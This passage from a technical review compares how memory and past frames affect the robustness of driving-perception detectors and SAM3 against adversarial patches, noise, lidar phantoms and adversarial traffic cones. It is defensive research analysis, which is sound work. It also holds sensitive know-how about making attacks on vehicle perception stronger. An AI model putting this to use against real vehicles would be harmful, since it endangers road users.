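Averaged over all these attacks, NDS was 14.93% for BEVDepth and 21.44% for BEVDepth4D. It was 10.69% for BEVDet and 15.86% for BEVDet4D. The versions with history also score higher without an attack, but they kept a lead under each of the four attacks:

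| NDS under attack (%) | BEVDepth | BEVDepth4D | BEVDet | BEVDet4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise against classes | 13.4 | 21.4 | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| Noise against boxes | 16.3 | 19.1 | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| Patches against classes | 13.4 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 18.9 |
| Patches against boxes | 18.9 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 21.6 |

These were white-box attacks on the multi-frame detectors, so the attacker could shape the perturbation to counteract the feature map carried over from past frames. The detectors still scored higher than their single-frame versions.

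Most of the lead in NDS comes from how accurately the detectors describe the objects they still find. Under attack, BEVDepth4D had an average mAP of 12.1%, compared with 9.2% for BEVDepth. Since mAP makes up half of NDS, this accounts for only 1.4 of the 6.5 points between them. For BEVDet and BEVDet4D, it accounts for 0.7 of 5.2 points. The rest comes from the five error terms. Xie and colleagues don't break these down for the four detectors, but velocity is the likely source, because an earlier frame improves velocity estimates most even without an attack. The table is consistent with this, since for both noise and patches the lead is smaller when the attack targets the boxes and so also pushes the velocity estimates away from the truth. A clean earlier frame therefore did less to keep real objects detected than the NDS figures suggest.

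An experiment by Cui and colleagues better isolates the effect of clean past frames, because it changes only the past frames and keeps the detector the same. They gave BEVFormer a current image containing their adversarial traffic cone. The past frames showed either the same adversarial cone or an ordinary one in the same place. They recorded the detector's highest confidence in a traffic cone within one metre of the true position. This averaged 0.79 when the cone was ordinary in every frame.

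Cui and colleagues optimised one adversarial cone with gradients through the detector's memory. When this cone appeared in both the current image and the past frames, confidence fell to 0.10. When the past frames showed an ordinary cone instead, confidence fell only to 0.24. The current image was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the past frames. For a cone optimised without those gradients, the figures were 0.13 and 0.23. An attacker who can alter only the current frame therefore gains nothing from optimising through the memory, which takes more computation.

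The attack still succeeded on most of the cones when the past frames were clean. Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it pushed the confidence from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The success rate was 71% to 73% with a clean history and 84% to 86% with an attacked one. The experiment did not test BEVFormer without history, so it shows that clean past frames are better than attacked ones, but not that they are better than no past frames.

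How much a clean history helps may also depend on whether the attacker hides an object or invents one. A car that was in view a moment ago is probably still there, but a recently empty stretch of road is weaker evidence that the road is still empty, because real cars keep driving into view. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of attack on laser scanners, with a roadside attacker using laser pulses to add a phantom vehicle to the scan or erase a real one. Each attack lasted up to 32 scans, or about three seconds, and followed an equally long clean interval. Multi-frame detectors therefore had a clean history when each attack began, which then filled with attacked scans.

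Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors, and the three with the highest clean accuracy all used several scans, from 4 to 32. Detectors with higher clean accuracy tended to be better at resisting object-removal attacks but reported phantom objects more often. This fits the reasoning about hidden and invented objects but only weakly supports it, because the nine detectors differ in much more than how many past scans they use. Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness against phantoms to the common practice of pasting objects from a database into training scenes.

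### One pattern against many histories

An attacker who designs a fixed patch has to average the gradients from many frames. Zhu and colleagues suggest that history "neutralizes" this average. In symbols, let $x_t$ be the images at frame $t$, $h_t$ the history and $y_t$ the true label. The gradient for a patch $\mathbf{p}$ at that frame, and the average over $n$ frames that the attacker follows, are

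$$g_t = \nabla_{\mathbf{p}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t, h_t, \mathbf{p}),\, y_t\big), \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t$$

For a single-frame detector, $h_t$ is absent, and two frames with the same images and labels give the same gradient. For a multi-frame detector, the gradients can differ even then, because the histories differ. If all the gradients have the same length $\|g\|$ and the average cosine between pairs of them is $c$, the length of the average is

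$$\|\bar{g}\| = \|g\|\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

For a small step of fixed length, the square root also gives the average increase in loss from a shared step as a fraction of the increase from a separate step for each frame. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames, so with $c = 0.8$, a shared step would achieve about 90% of the increase from separate steps. If differing histories lowered $c$ to 0.25, it would achieve about half.

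The values of $c$ are invented for illustration, since Zhu and colleagues did not report how well the gradients agree. They offered the idea as "a possible explanation" for their results but did not test it.

The results themselves come mainly from a comparison between BEVFormer and DETR3D. DETR3D is a single-frame detector with the same image network as BEVFormer, but it builds no BEV map. Zhu and colleagues tested both with their scene-long and class patches, and with patches made separately for each object in each frame. The table gives NDS for patches that cover 5% and 10% of the object:

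| NDS (%), patch size 5% / 10% | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.2 | 47.9 |
| One patch per object for the whole scene | 28.3 / 23.2 | 35.0 / 29.0 |
| One patch per class for the whole dataset | 29.5 / 22.8 | 35.9 / 24.0 |
| A new patch for each object in each frame | 16.8 / 12.5 | 15.9 / 11.0 |

BEVFormer already scored 5.7 points more than DETR3D without an attack. With patches that stay the same throughout a scene, its lead was 6.7 points at the smaller patch size and 5.8 at the larger one, and it had the highest score of the five camera-only detectors. With class patches, its lead over DETR3D fell from 6.4 points at a patch size of 5% to 1.2 at 10%.

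BEVFormer and DETR3D differ in both their use of history and their use of a BEV map, so this comparison can't separate the two. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues therefore also compared BEVDet with BEVDet4D, and BEVFormer with a static version that they re-implemented without history. With scene-long patches at 5%, BEVDet scored 12.7% and BEVDet4D 17.5%, while static BEVFormer scored 30.3% and BEVFormer 35.0%. With class patches of the same size, BEVDet scored 15.4% and BEVDet4D 21.3%, while static BEVFormer scored 32.9% and BEVFormer 35.9%. The version with history scored higher in all four comparisons. This is the best evidence for the view that past frames protect a detector against fixed patterns, because both detectors in each pair build a BEV map.

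BEVFormer's lead could still have another cause. If the optimisation ignored the patches' effect on the detector's memory, the patches for BEVFormer were weaker than they could have been. Cui and colleagues found only a modest gain from accounting for this effect, but they used a different object and objective. Measuring how closely gradients with and without history agree would test Zhu and colleagues' explanation more directly.

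A different kind of reused perturbation gave a much larger advantage. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) shifted the colours of the camera images, scaled and moved them, or added motion blur. A search algorithm chose the settings by querying the detector, without access to its gradients. On the full nuScenes validation set, it optimised the settings on the first frame of each scene, reused them for the next 19 frames, and repeated this from the 21st frame. The target was the small version of BEVFormer, with its history switched on or off.

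The colour attack lowered mAP from 37.0% to 26.7% with history and from 13.2% to 0.7% without it. Scaling and moving the images left mAP at 18.1% with history and 0.6% without, and blur left it at 25.5% with history and 0.7% without.

These gaps overstate the protection. Switching off the history cut the detector's mAP by almost two thirds before any attack, so the comparison is with a badly weakened detector. The attack also suited the version without history better. The search for its settings used the first frame of a scene, when BEVFormer has no stored map, but the settings then had to work on later frames that did have a history. The protective view predicts this difficulty for a fixed perturbation, but an attacker could reduce it by optimising over several frames with their histories.

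In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues optimised the perturbations without using history, then reused the altered images on the versions with history. The small BEVFormer was again more robust with history, but the larger base version was slightly less robust. An attack that ignores history should favour detectors that use it, so the base version's result counts against the view that history generally protects a detector.

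Past frames might also help when a patch fools the detector in some frames but not in others. *AdvSerial* (2026), which develops patches against roadside pedestrian detectors, includes a test on Sparse4D-v3, a multi-frame detector for driving. Several older patches did poorly against it. *AdvSerial* attributes this to their effects varying from frame to frame, so that combining frames filtered them out. The paper's own patch, whose effect was consistent across cameras, evaded the detector. However, the older patches targeted detectors that find rectangles in single images, and they may have transferred badly to a three-dimensional detector. To separate the two explanations, *AdvSerial* would need to test a version of Sparse4D-v3 that doesn't use past frames.

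### Perturbations made for a single frame

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, BEVFormer's advantage appeared only against universal perturbations. When they made a new patch for each object in each frame, BEVFormer scored 15.9% and DETR3D scored 16.8% at a patch size of 5%. BEVFormer also scored lower at 1%, 2% and 10%, despite its higher score without an attack.

Noise gave the same result. Under ten steps of PGD, BEVFormer had a lower NDS than DETR3D at all seven budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. At 1/255, BEVFormer scored 11.7% and DETR3D 15.9%. BEVFormer's mAP at this budget was 1.6%. The paper's main text gives 6.3%, but the full results list that figure under the weaker one-step method, FGSM.

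Zhu and colleagues also placed their 3D consistent patches on objects in view of two cameras at once, but optimised them separately for each frame. At a patch size of 5%, BEVFormer scored 14.8% and DETR3D 15.2%, although BEVFormer had led by 5.9 points on the same objects without an attack. BEVFormer had an advantage under attack only when the patch had to stay the same over time or across a whole class, as well as being consistent in space.

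This pattern fits the explanation about averaged gradients. With a single frame ($n = 1$), there is nothing to average, so differences between histories can't weaken the attack. But this doesn't confirm the explanation, because Zhu and colleagues made the single-frame comparison only between BEVFormer and DETR3D. They attribute BEVFormer's weakness to its BEV map, where noise produced strong responses in empty areas and many false detections. The noise disturbed both detectors' image features by nearly the same amount, so the difference must arise after those features are extracted, and that part of BEVFormer includes the memory as well as the map.

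The closer pairs in the appendix could have separated the two, but Zhu and colleagues report only universal-patch results for them. Xie and colleagues did attack BEVDet4D with perturbations made for a single frame, and BEVDet4D scored higher than BEVDet, but its earlier frame was clean.

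## The view that past frames expose a detector

When Xie and colleagues altered every frame of a video, the larger version of BEVFormer scored lower with its history than without it. BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D, whose earlier frames stayed clean, scored higher with their history than without it. The view that past frames expose a detector therefore depends on the attacker being able to alter those frames as well as the current one. More altered images then influence the output, and a corrupted feature can stay in memory after its frame has passed. The attacker may not need access to the video stream, because a printed patch on a parked car stays in view for many frames.

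### More images for the attacker to change

Suppose an attacker may change every colour value in every frame by up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small, the largest possible increase in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \epsilon \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \big\|\nabla_{x_{t-j}}\mathcal{L}\big\|_1$$

Here $x_{t-j}$ is the frame $j$ steps before the current one, $n$ is the number of frames the detector uses, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A single-frame detector has only the $j=0$ term. Each earlier frame adds a term that can't be negative, so every extra frame would help the attacker if the detector still relied on the current frame as much as a single-frame detector does.

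A detector with history probably relies less on the current frame, though. If it averaged the features of $n$ similar frames, its sensitivity to each frame would be about $1/n$ as large, and its total sensitivity would be about the same as with one frame. History would then neither help nor hurt against an attacker who altered all the frames. More input frames therefore don't necessarily make a detector more vulnerable. Only experiments can show whether training with history makes it more sensitive in total.

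Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested how badly universal perturbations damage the late slow fusion network, which uses four frames. They trained it on KITTI and on nuScenes, in each case once for cars only and once for cars and pedestrians. None of the four versions had a defence. The table gives average precision for the versions with one class and mAP for those with two:

| Score (%) | No attack | Patch | Noise, 5/255 | Noise, 10/255 |
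|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, one class | 74.82 | 13.62 | 34.73 | 2.08 |
| KITTI, two classes | 50.93 | 4.36 | 34.49 | 4.43 |
| nuScenes, one class | 73.20 | 6.20 | 9.03 | 0.15 |
| nuScenes, two classes | 27.55 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The two-class nuScenes version kept less than 4% of its clean score under each attack. In three of the four versions, the small patch did more damage than noise of 5/255 over the whole image. Past frames were clearly not an "inherent defense" here. The results also weaken the case for Zhu and colleagues' idea about averaged gradients, since one pattern defeated the detector across thousands of sequences with different histories.

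However, Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not attack a single-frame detector for comparison, so their scores show that a four-frame detector is vulnerable, but not that it is more vulnerable than one that uses only the current frame. Single-frame detectors also collapse under attack, as Faster-RCNN and SSD300 did when Wei and colleagues attacked them.

Scores from another paper can't replace the missing comparison, because the same design can give very different results on two datasets at the same noise level. Under noise of 5/255, the one-class network kept 46% of its clean score on KITTI but only 12% on nuScenes.

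Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as it covered more of the preceding frames, which fits the argument about extra inputs. But they also compared the network with versions that use two or three frames, and concluded that a longer history makes the network more robust.

### Errors in BEVFormer's memory

Xie and colleagues attacked BEVFormer-Base with and without its history, a comparison the 2022 study lacks. They altered every frame, so the BEV memory carried into each new frame also came from attacked images. Across all the noise and patch attacks, NDS averaged 14.45% with history and 15.85% without. On clean images, it was 51.76% with history and 41.28% without.

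The lower NDS doesn't mean that the detector found fewer objects. Its mAP under attack was 8.46% with history and 8.33% without, so the whole deficit comes from the errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes. The results also vary with the type of attack:

| NDS / mAP under attack (%) | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Noise against classes | 15.6 / 6.2 | 13.3 / 5.6 |
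| Noise against boxes | 13.9 / 8.9 | 13.1 / 10.2 |
| Patches against classes | 17.8 / 7.1 | 16.9 / 7.7 |
| Patches against boxes | 19.1 / 15.6 | 19.1 / 15.6 |

Using past frames did the most harm under noise attacks on class predictions, which require access to the camera data, and made no difference under patch attacks on box predictions. A gap of 1.4 points on the small nuScenes-mini set is weak evidence for a general rule, and BEVFormer-Small had a higher NDS under attack when it used past frames.

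To look at the memory itself, Xie and colleagues compared BEVFormer's BEV features under attack with those from clean video. In one test, they attacked every frame. In the other, they attacked only frame 11:

| Error in BEV features | Frame 1 | Frame 3 | Frame 5 | Frame 7 | Frame 9 | Frame 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame attacked | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Only frame 11 attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

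Xie and colleagues describe this as an accumulation of errors. The error more than doubles between frames 1 and 3 but then levels off between 0.22 and 0.28. Part of the early rise may occur because BEVFormer has no stored map at frame 1 and processes that frame differently. Frame 11 allows a better comparison, since the detector had a long history in both tests. The error at that frame was 0.22 with an attacked history and 0.16 with a clean one, so the attacked history added 0.06, or about a quarter of the total.

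An error that levels off could still take a long time to fade once the attack stops. In a simple model, each attacked frame adds an error $a$, and each update of the memory keeps a share $\lambda$ of the old error:

$$e_t = \lambda\, e_{t-1} + a, \qquad e_\infty = \frac{a}{1-\lambda}$$

With $a = 0.16$ and a final level of 0.25, the average from frame 3 onwards, $\lambda$ is 0.36. After the attack, the error would fall below a tenth of its level in three frames, or 1.5 seconds at the spacing of labelled nuScenes frames. This assumes that errors from different frames push the features in the same direction. If the directions are unrelated, the squares of the errors add up instead:

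$$e_t^2 = \lambda^2 e_{t-1}^2 + a^2$$

The same two numbers then give a $\lambda$ of about 0.77, and the error would take nine frames, or 4.5 seconds, to fall that far. The published errors fit both versions. Measuring the error for several frames after an attack ends would show which version is more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tracked how laser-scanner detectors performed after an attack ended. In one test, the attacker erased a vehicle from the scans. A four-scan version of the detector CenterPoint missed the vehicle about 90% of the time when all four scans were attacked, but only about 15% of the time once the newest scan was clean and the other three were still corrupted. For PTT, which uses 32 scans, the miss rate fell from about 85% to 10%. The corrupted history still had an effect, but a small one. These detectors use a fixed number of past scans, so a detector like BEVFormer,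 whose memory has no such limit, may recover differently.

### An attack aimed at the memory

The attack on BEVFormer-Base went through the video frame by frame, so any harm to later frames was a side effect. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, deliberately attacked the model's memory of past frames. Their main target was SAM3, which they tested on video object segmentation instead of object detection. In the standard segmentation task, a user marks an object in the first frame, and the model outlines it in all later frames. SAM3 permanently stores features of the object from the first frame, adds entries from later ones, and compares each new image with this memory to find the object again.

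The attack adds one universal noise pattern, with a budget of 10/255, to every frame. In the first frame, the training loss pushes the stored features towards what the model would store if no object were marked. In later frames, it evens out the features the model gets by comparing the image with its memory, so that no location stands out as the object. Earlier attacks were mostly designed to empty the outline in the output. Shen and colleagues found that traces of the object remained in the memory even when the outline was empty, which could let the model find the object again later.

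They also introduced measures of how soon an attack works and how long it lasts. Let $V$ be the frames in which the model's score is above 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without an attack, and let $C$ be the frames in $V$ where the attack at least halves that score. Then

$$\text{latency} = \frac{\text{position in } V \text{ of the first frame in } C}{|V|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|V|}$$

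If no frame collapses, latency is 100%. Delayed coverage is the coverage from frame $k$ onwards when the attack begins at frame $k$. The table compares the attack with UAP-SAM2, the strongest earlier attack by overall score, on the 30 validation videos of the DAVIS17 dataset. The user marked each object with a full outline. Without an attack, SAM3 scored 92.2 out of 100.

| Attack on SAM3 | Score | Latency | Coverage | Delayed coverage, $k=20$ |
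|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2 | 55.4 | 52.5% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | 8.4 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 88.1% |

SAM3 withstood UAP-SAM2 in most frames, but the attack that targeted its memory took effect almost at once, and the model rarely recovered. When Shen and colleagues altered only the first frame, the score still fell to 23.3, the clearest evidence that a corrupted feature can affect later frames. When they altered every frame except the first, it fell to 9.6, so a clean first frame in permanent storage gave the model almost no protection.

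This kind of persistence is probably less dangerous for a detector than for SAM3. After the first frame, SAM3 relies only on its memory to identify the object it is following. A car detector looks for every car in each new image, so it can find a car again even if its memory no longer contains that car.

The damage also doesn't depend only on a long chain of corrupted memories. Shen and colleagues ran the attack on SAM2.1, an earlier model, and randomly dropped 75% of the memory entries that didn't come from the frame the user had marked. This raised the model's score only from 12.1 to 18.2. The attack on SAM3 still worked when the model received a correct outline every other frame. Shen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker on older designs without an explicit memory, but they didn't compare SAM3 with a version without one.

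### Objects that stay in view

Li, Xiang and colleagues point out that earlier studies found that multi-frame inputs help detectors resist flat perturbations added to the images. They argue that a practical attack needs a three-dimensional object that keeps working as the camera moves. Such an object would also corrupt the past frames. Cui and colleagues' traffic cone, for example, lowered BEVFormer's confidence further when it appeared in the past frames as well as the current one.

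Cui and colleagues ran a related test on the camera-and-laser detector BEVFusion, inserting the cone into either the current laser sweep only or all ten sweeps. Including an ordinary cone in the earlier sweeps raised BEVFusion's confidence from 0.33 to 0.44. For a cone with adversarial colours and shape, confidence was 0.19 with the current sweep only and 0.18 with all ten. The adversarial cone therefore removed the benefit of repeated sweeps, but the extra sweeps barely worsened detection.

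An object can also stay in view but fool the detector only some of the time. Cui and colleagues optimised another cone for several viewing angles at 6.5 metres. BEVFormer's average confidence in it was 0.07 at that distance, 0.28 at 8 metres and 0.60 at 10 metres. A car driving towards the cone would therefore often detect it from further away, then lose it as it got closer.

The evidence against using past frames is stronger for phantom objects. Zhang and colleagues replayed the laser points of recorded vehicles 15 to 20 metres from the car, without optimising them against any particular detector. The phantom either moved with the car or stayed at a fixed place in the world. Their benchmark includes CenterPoint with one and four scans, and another detector, MSF, with four and eight. The table gives the attacks' success rates for phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points. The last two rows are for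 attacks that hide a real vehicle by erasing points from a sector of the scan.

| Attack success (%) | CenterPoint, 1 scan | CenterPoint, 4 scans | MSF, 4 scans | MSF, 8 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom moving with the car | 10 | 29 | 35 | 39 |
| Phantom fixed in the world | 32 | 45 | 46 | 54 |
| Hidden vehicle, 10° sector | 90 | 75 | 73 | 72 |
| Hidden vehicle, 60° sector | 77 | 59 | 53 | 54 |

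In both pairs, the version with more scans reported more phantoms, including when the phantoms had fewer points. A false vehicle plausibly becomes more convincing when it appears in scan after scan. Additional scans helped CenterPoint against hidden vehicles but made almost no difference to MSF.

The scoring rule may explain part of this pattern. A phantom counts as a success only if the detector's box overlaps the phantom's box by at least 70%, and a vehicle counts as hidden if no box overlaps it that well. A detector that places its boxes more accurately will therefore seem more vulnerable to phantoms and less vulnerable to attacks that hide vehicles, even if it is equally easy to fool. This could partly explain CenterPoint's results, since its clean mAP rose from 65.7% to 69.1% with four scans. It is a less likely explanation for MSF, which scored 74.7% with four scans and 74.4% with eight.

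To examine whether memory itself caused the weakness against phantoms, Zhang and colleagues added a small memory module to PHiM, a detector that processes each scan in sectors as it arrives. The module keeps an estimate of which parts of the scene are occupied and compares it with the new data before detection. With the module, phantoms succeeded more often in five of six settings, by up to 5.7 percentage points, while attacks that hide vehicles succeeded slightly less often in all six.

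They concluded that errors building up over time were unlikely to be the whole cause, because the attack in this test used only a single frame. They thought a more likely cause was the objects pasted into training scenes, which may train detectors to treat phantoms as real. But PHiM's training data was the same with and without the memory module, so pasted objects alone can't explain why adding the module made the phantoms more successful. The module also raised clean mAP from 49.0% to 54.3%, and the better detector may simply have recognised vehicle-shaped groups of points more often, whether real or not.

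## Which frames the attacker controls

Whether past frames help or hurt a detector under attack depends first on which frames the attacker can perturb. Xie and colleagues found that clean past frames helped BEVDet4D and attacked past frames hurt BEVFormer-Base, but these are different detectors, so the contrast proves little by itself. Experiments that keep the detector the same and change only which frames are perturbed are better evidence. In such experiments on the late slow fusion network and on BEVFormer, the attack was stronger when it covered past frames as well as the current one.

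### A memory small enough to calculate by hand

An invented example shows why the choice of frames matters. Suppose a detector's memory is a single number $h_t$. At each frame, the detector keeps 60% of the old value and adds 40% of a feature $x_t$ from the new image:

$$h_t = 0.6\,h_{t-1} + 0.4\,x_t$$

Suppose also that the attacker can shift the feature by 1 in any frame they control. One attacked frame shifts the memory by 0.4. If the next two frames are clean, the shift fades to 0.24 and then to 0.144. Three attacked frames in a row leave shifts of 0.144, 0.24 and 0.4, which add up to 0.784. After $n$ consecutive attacked frames, the total is $1 - 0.6^n$, which approaches 1.

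| Attacked frames in a row | Shift at the last attacked frame | One clean frame later | Two clean frames later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.384 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.470 | 0.282 |
| Very many | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.360 |

A single-frame detector would have $h_t = x_t$, so the attack would shift its feature by the full 1 at once, and the shift would disappear with the next clean frame. In this example, memory weakens a short attack, makes almost no difference to a long one, and prolongs the damage after either has ended. Memory will therefore seem to protect the detector if only the first attacked frame is tested, and to harm it if only the frames just after an attack are tested.

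Past frames can also affect the memory more than the current one does. If the attacker alters three frames and leaves the fourth clean, the memory at the fourth frame shifts by 0.470, compared with 0.4 if the attacker alters only the fourth.

Real detectors aren't this simple. BEVFormer computes the weight of each point in the old map from its own features, so a perturbation can change the weights (0.6 and 0.4 in the example) as well as the feature. Shifts from different frames may point in different directions and partly cancel. The example's weights also sum to 1, but training could make a multi-frame detector more sensitive in total than a single-frame one. The example has no threshold, whereas in a real detector a shift of 0.4 may have no effect and a shift of 0.6 may make it miss a car. The formula doesn't fit late slow fusion, where a frame contributes to four predictions and then drops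 out.

The example's weights are also invented. In BEVFormer, a single attacked frame produced about three quarters of the BEV feature error that Xie and colleagues measured under continuous attack, compared with 40% in the example. By that measure, BEVFormer depends more on the current frame than the detector in the example does.

### Altering part of a four-frame window

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested which frames matter in the late slow fusion network by adding noise to only part of its four-frame window. They used universal noise with a budget of 10/255 against the version that detects only cars on KITTI. In one series of tests, they made the noise for all four frames together and then added it to some of them. In the other, they made new noise for each combination of frames. The table gives the average precision for cars:

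| Frames attacked | Noise made for all four frames (%) | Noise made for the attacked frames only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.82 | 74.82 |
| Oldest frame only | 70.68 | 58.46 |
| Seven other partial attacks | 67.02 to 3.80 | 45.43 to 2.74 |
| All four | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Attacking only some of the window's four frames can be almost as effective as attacking all of them. The strongest partial attack left an average precision of 3.80% with the reused noise and 2.74% with noise made for that combination of frames.

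On a moving car, some of these combinations occur in sequence, because a frame altered once moves back through the window until it is the oldest. With the reused noise, which is the same in every position, altering only the oldest frame lowered average precision by about four points. The effect of altering a single frame would therefore have almost worn off by the fourth prediction. An attack that continues for four frames or more fills the window, and average precision falls to about 2% and stays there.

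Noise made specifically for the oldest frame lowered average precision by 16.4 points, about four times as much as the reused noise. The three newer frames were clean, including the current one, in which the network has to find the cars. So a clean current frame doesn't guarantee a correct output. But to exploit this, an attacker would have to insert the noise three predictions in advance and accept whatever effect it had on the predictions in between.

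Optimising the noise for only the attacked frames, rather than reusing noise made for the whole four-frame window, strengthened every partial attack. It lowered average precision from 50.84% to 22.14% in one combination and from 23.91% to 5.77% in another. The likely reason is that the network mixes features from neighbouring frames, so whole-window noise can depend on all four frames being corrupted and becomes less effective when some are clean. Tests that reuse whole-window noise therefore underestimate an attacker who knows in advance which frames they will control.

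The effect of altering only the current frame is less clear. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that the attack works best on the frames immediately before the current one, and that altering only the current frame is "significantly weaker", but they don't say which attack it is weaker than. They also report that a single altered frame causes a larger error the later it comes in the sequence. By that rule, the current frame should be the most damaging single frame to attack, because it comes last.

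These statements are compatible if attacking the current frame alone is less effective than attacking a group of frames that includes the ones just before it. That would make sense because each image goes through its own stem, so an attack on the current image leaves three of the four sets of features untouched until the network starts to mix them. A car that has barely moved since the previous frame appears in nearly the same place in those clean features, and the noise in one frame has to outweigh them. The reported findings do not establish the stronger claim that the frame just before the current one matters more than the current frame.

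### The same current image with a different past

In the corresponding experiment on BEVFormer, Cui and colleagues changed their traffic cone's colours only in the past images. They tried three positions for the cone in each of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes, always 6.5 metres ahead. Of these 450 placements, they kept the 181 in which BEVFormer and their two camera-and-laser detectors all detected an ordinary cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. The results therefore cover only cones that were easy to detect without the attack.

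The comparison includes two adversarial cones, one optimised with gradients through the BEV memory and one with the gradients stopped there. The table gives BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone, and the share of placements in which the attack pushed that confidence below 0.3:

| | Ordinary cone in past frames | Adversarial cone in past frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients stopped at the memory | 0.229 / 72.9% | 0.125 / 84.0% |
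| Gradients through the memory | 0.239 / 71.3% | 0.103 / 85.6% |

Putting the adversarial cone into the past frames lowered the detector's confidence by 0.10 for one cone and 0.14 for the other. The choice of optimisation method changed confidence by about 0.02 at most. Controlling the past frames therefore had roughly five times the effect of using the more elaborate optimisation.

Making the cone adversarial in the current image alone still caused at least four fifths of the full attack's reduction in BEVFormer's confidence, which averaged 0.793 when the cone was ordinary in every frame. The order of the comparison may explain part of this, since a confidence that has already fallen to 0.24 can't fall much further. Random colour changes about as visible as the adversarial ones left BEVFormer's confidence at 0.823, so unusual colours alone don't explain the drop.

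The cone was further away in most of the simulated past frames, which would make them less useful to the attacker. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, a cone that is now 6.5 metres ahead was 11.5 metres ahead one labelled frame earlier, and looked little more than half as wide. On the other hand, the simulation drew the cone into the camera images without checking whether anything stood in front of it. The distant cone would therefore have stayed visible even when a car should have hidden it, so the detector may have received more adversarial images than it would on a real road.

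The current frame was adversarial in all four cells of the table. The experiment did not test the opposite case, in which the past frames show the adversarial cone and the current frame shows an ordinary one. The results therefore don't measure how much of the attack remains in memory once the current frame is clean.

### What counts as a clean past

For BEVFusion, which uses nine earlier laser sweeps as its history, Cui and colleagues compared three ways of adding the cone. They inserted it only into the current sweep, copied its current laser points into the earlier sweeps, or calculated which points the laser would have hit from each of the car's earlier positions. The adversarial cone in this test had altered colours and a slightly deformed shape.

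| Cone in the laser sweeps | Confidence, ordinary cone | Confidence, adversarial cone | Drop | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current sweep only | 0.327 | 0.191 | 0.136 | 77.9% |
| Current points copied into earlier sweeps | 0.395 | 0.246 | 0.149 | 58.6% |
| Points calculated for each sweep | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 82.3% |

Copying points across sweeps makes BEVFusion look much safer than it is. The attack hides 59% of the cones with copied points and 82% with a more realistic history, in which points are calculated separately for each sweep. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 15 to 33 percentage points, so chance variation between scenes is an unlikely explanation. Separately calculated points cover more of the cone's surface than copied points, which repeat one incomplete outline. Cui and colleagues also chose the deformation using sweeps with separately calculated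 points, so the attack may fit those better.

The success rate for the current sweep alone probably overstates the attack's effect, because it counts all 181 placements, including any where the detector would have missed an ordinary cone. An ordinary cone that appeared in just one sweep had an average confidence of only 0.327, so some probably fell below 0.3 without the attack. The drop in confidence is a better measure here, and it was about half as large as with a full history. The adversarial cone's final confidence was almost the same in both cases, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

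Clean past frames can help a detector find a hidden object only if the object was already in them. BEVFormer's clean past images showed an ordinary cone, which is evidence that a cone is there, but BEVFusion's earlier sweeps in the current-only test showed no cone, as if the cone had just appeared.

Even unaltered laser data may not protect a detector against a single altered camera image. In another test, Cui and colleagues put the adversarial cone into the front camera image and left an ordinary cone in every laser sweep, current and past. BEVFusion's confidence fell only from 0.443 to 0.372. DeepInteraction, the other camera-and-laser detector, had the ordinary cone in the current sweep and ten earlier ones, yet its confidence fell from 0.543 to 0.049 and the attack succeeded in all 181 placements.

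This result doesn't separate the value of past sweeps from that of the current sweep, because Cui and colleagues replaced all the sweeps together. It does show that a clean history protects a detector only as far as the detector relies on it. In the reverse test, they put the adversarial shape into the sweeps and an ordinary cone into the image. DeepInteraction's confidence fell only to 0.366, while BEVFusion's fell to 0.241. The best input to attack therefore depends on the detector, and can't be determined from the number of frames it uses alone.

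### When an attack ignores the memory

A detector's score under an attack is only an upper limit on how well it would do against the worst possible attack. If the attack was poorly designed for that detector, the limit is too high. An attack on a multi-frame detector can also fail to account for how its own perturbation affects the detector's history. A single-frame detector has no history, so comparing the two under the same incomplete attack will favour the multi-frame detector.

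The one-number memory shows when the omission matters. Suppose a sticker stays on a car, and brightening one spot on it shifts the current feature by 1 in the direction the attacker wants. In the previous frame, the sticker looked different, and brightening the same spot shifted that feature by 2 in the other direction. The total effect on the memory is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.24 \times (-2) = -0.08$$

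An attack that treats the memory as a constant includes only the 0.4, so it brightens the spot, which slightly weakens the real attack. If brightening had shifted both features by 1 in the same direction, the total would have been 0.64. Ignoring the memory would then have underestimated the effect but led to the same choice of colour. Ignoring the memory therefore weakens the attack most when a change that helps in one frame hurts in another.

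Gradients through the memory made little difference for the cone that Cui and colleagues used against BEVFormer. With adversarial past frames, using these gradients lowered confidence by a further 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040). The attack succeeded in 155 of the 181 placements instead of 152, and the interval for this difference includes zero. The intervals cover variation between scenes, but not the chance that rerunning the same optimisation would have produced a better or worse cone.

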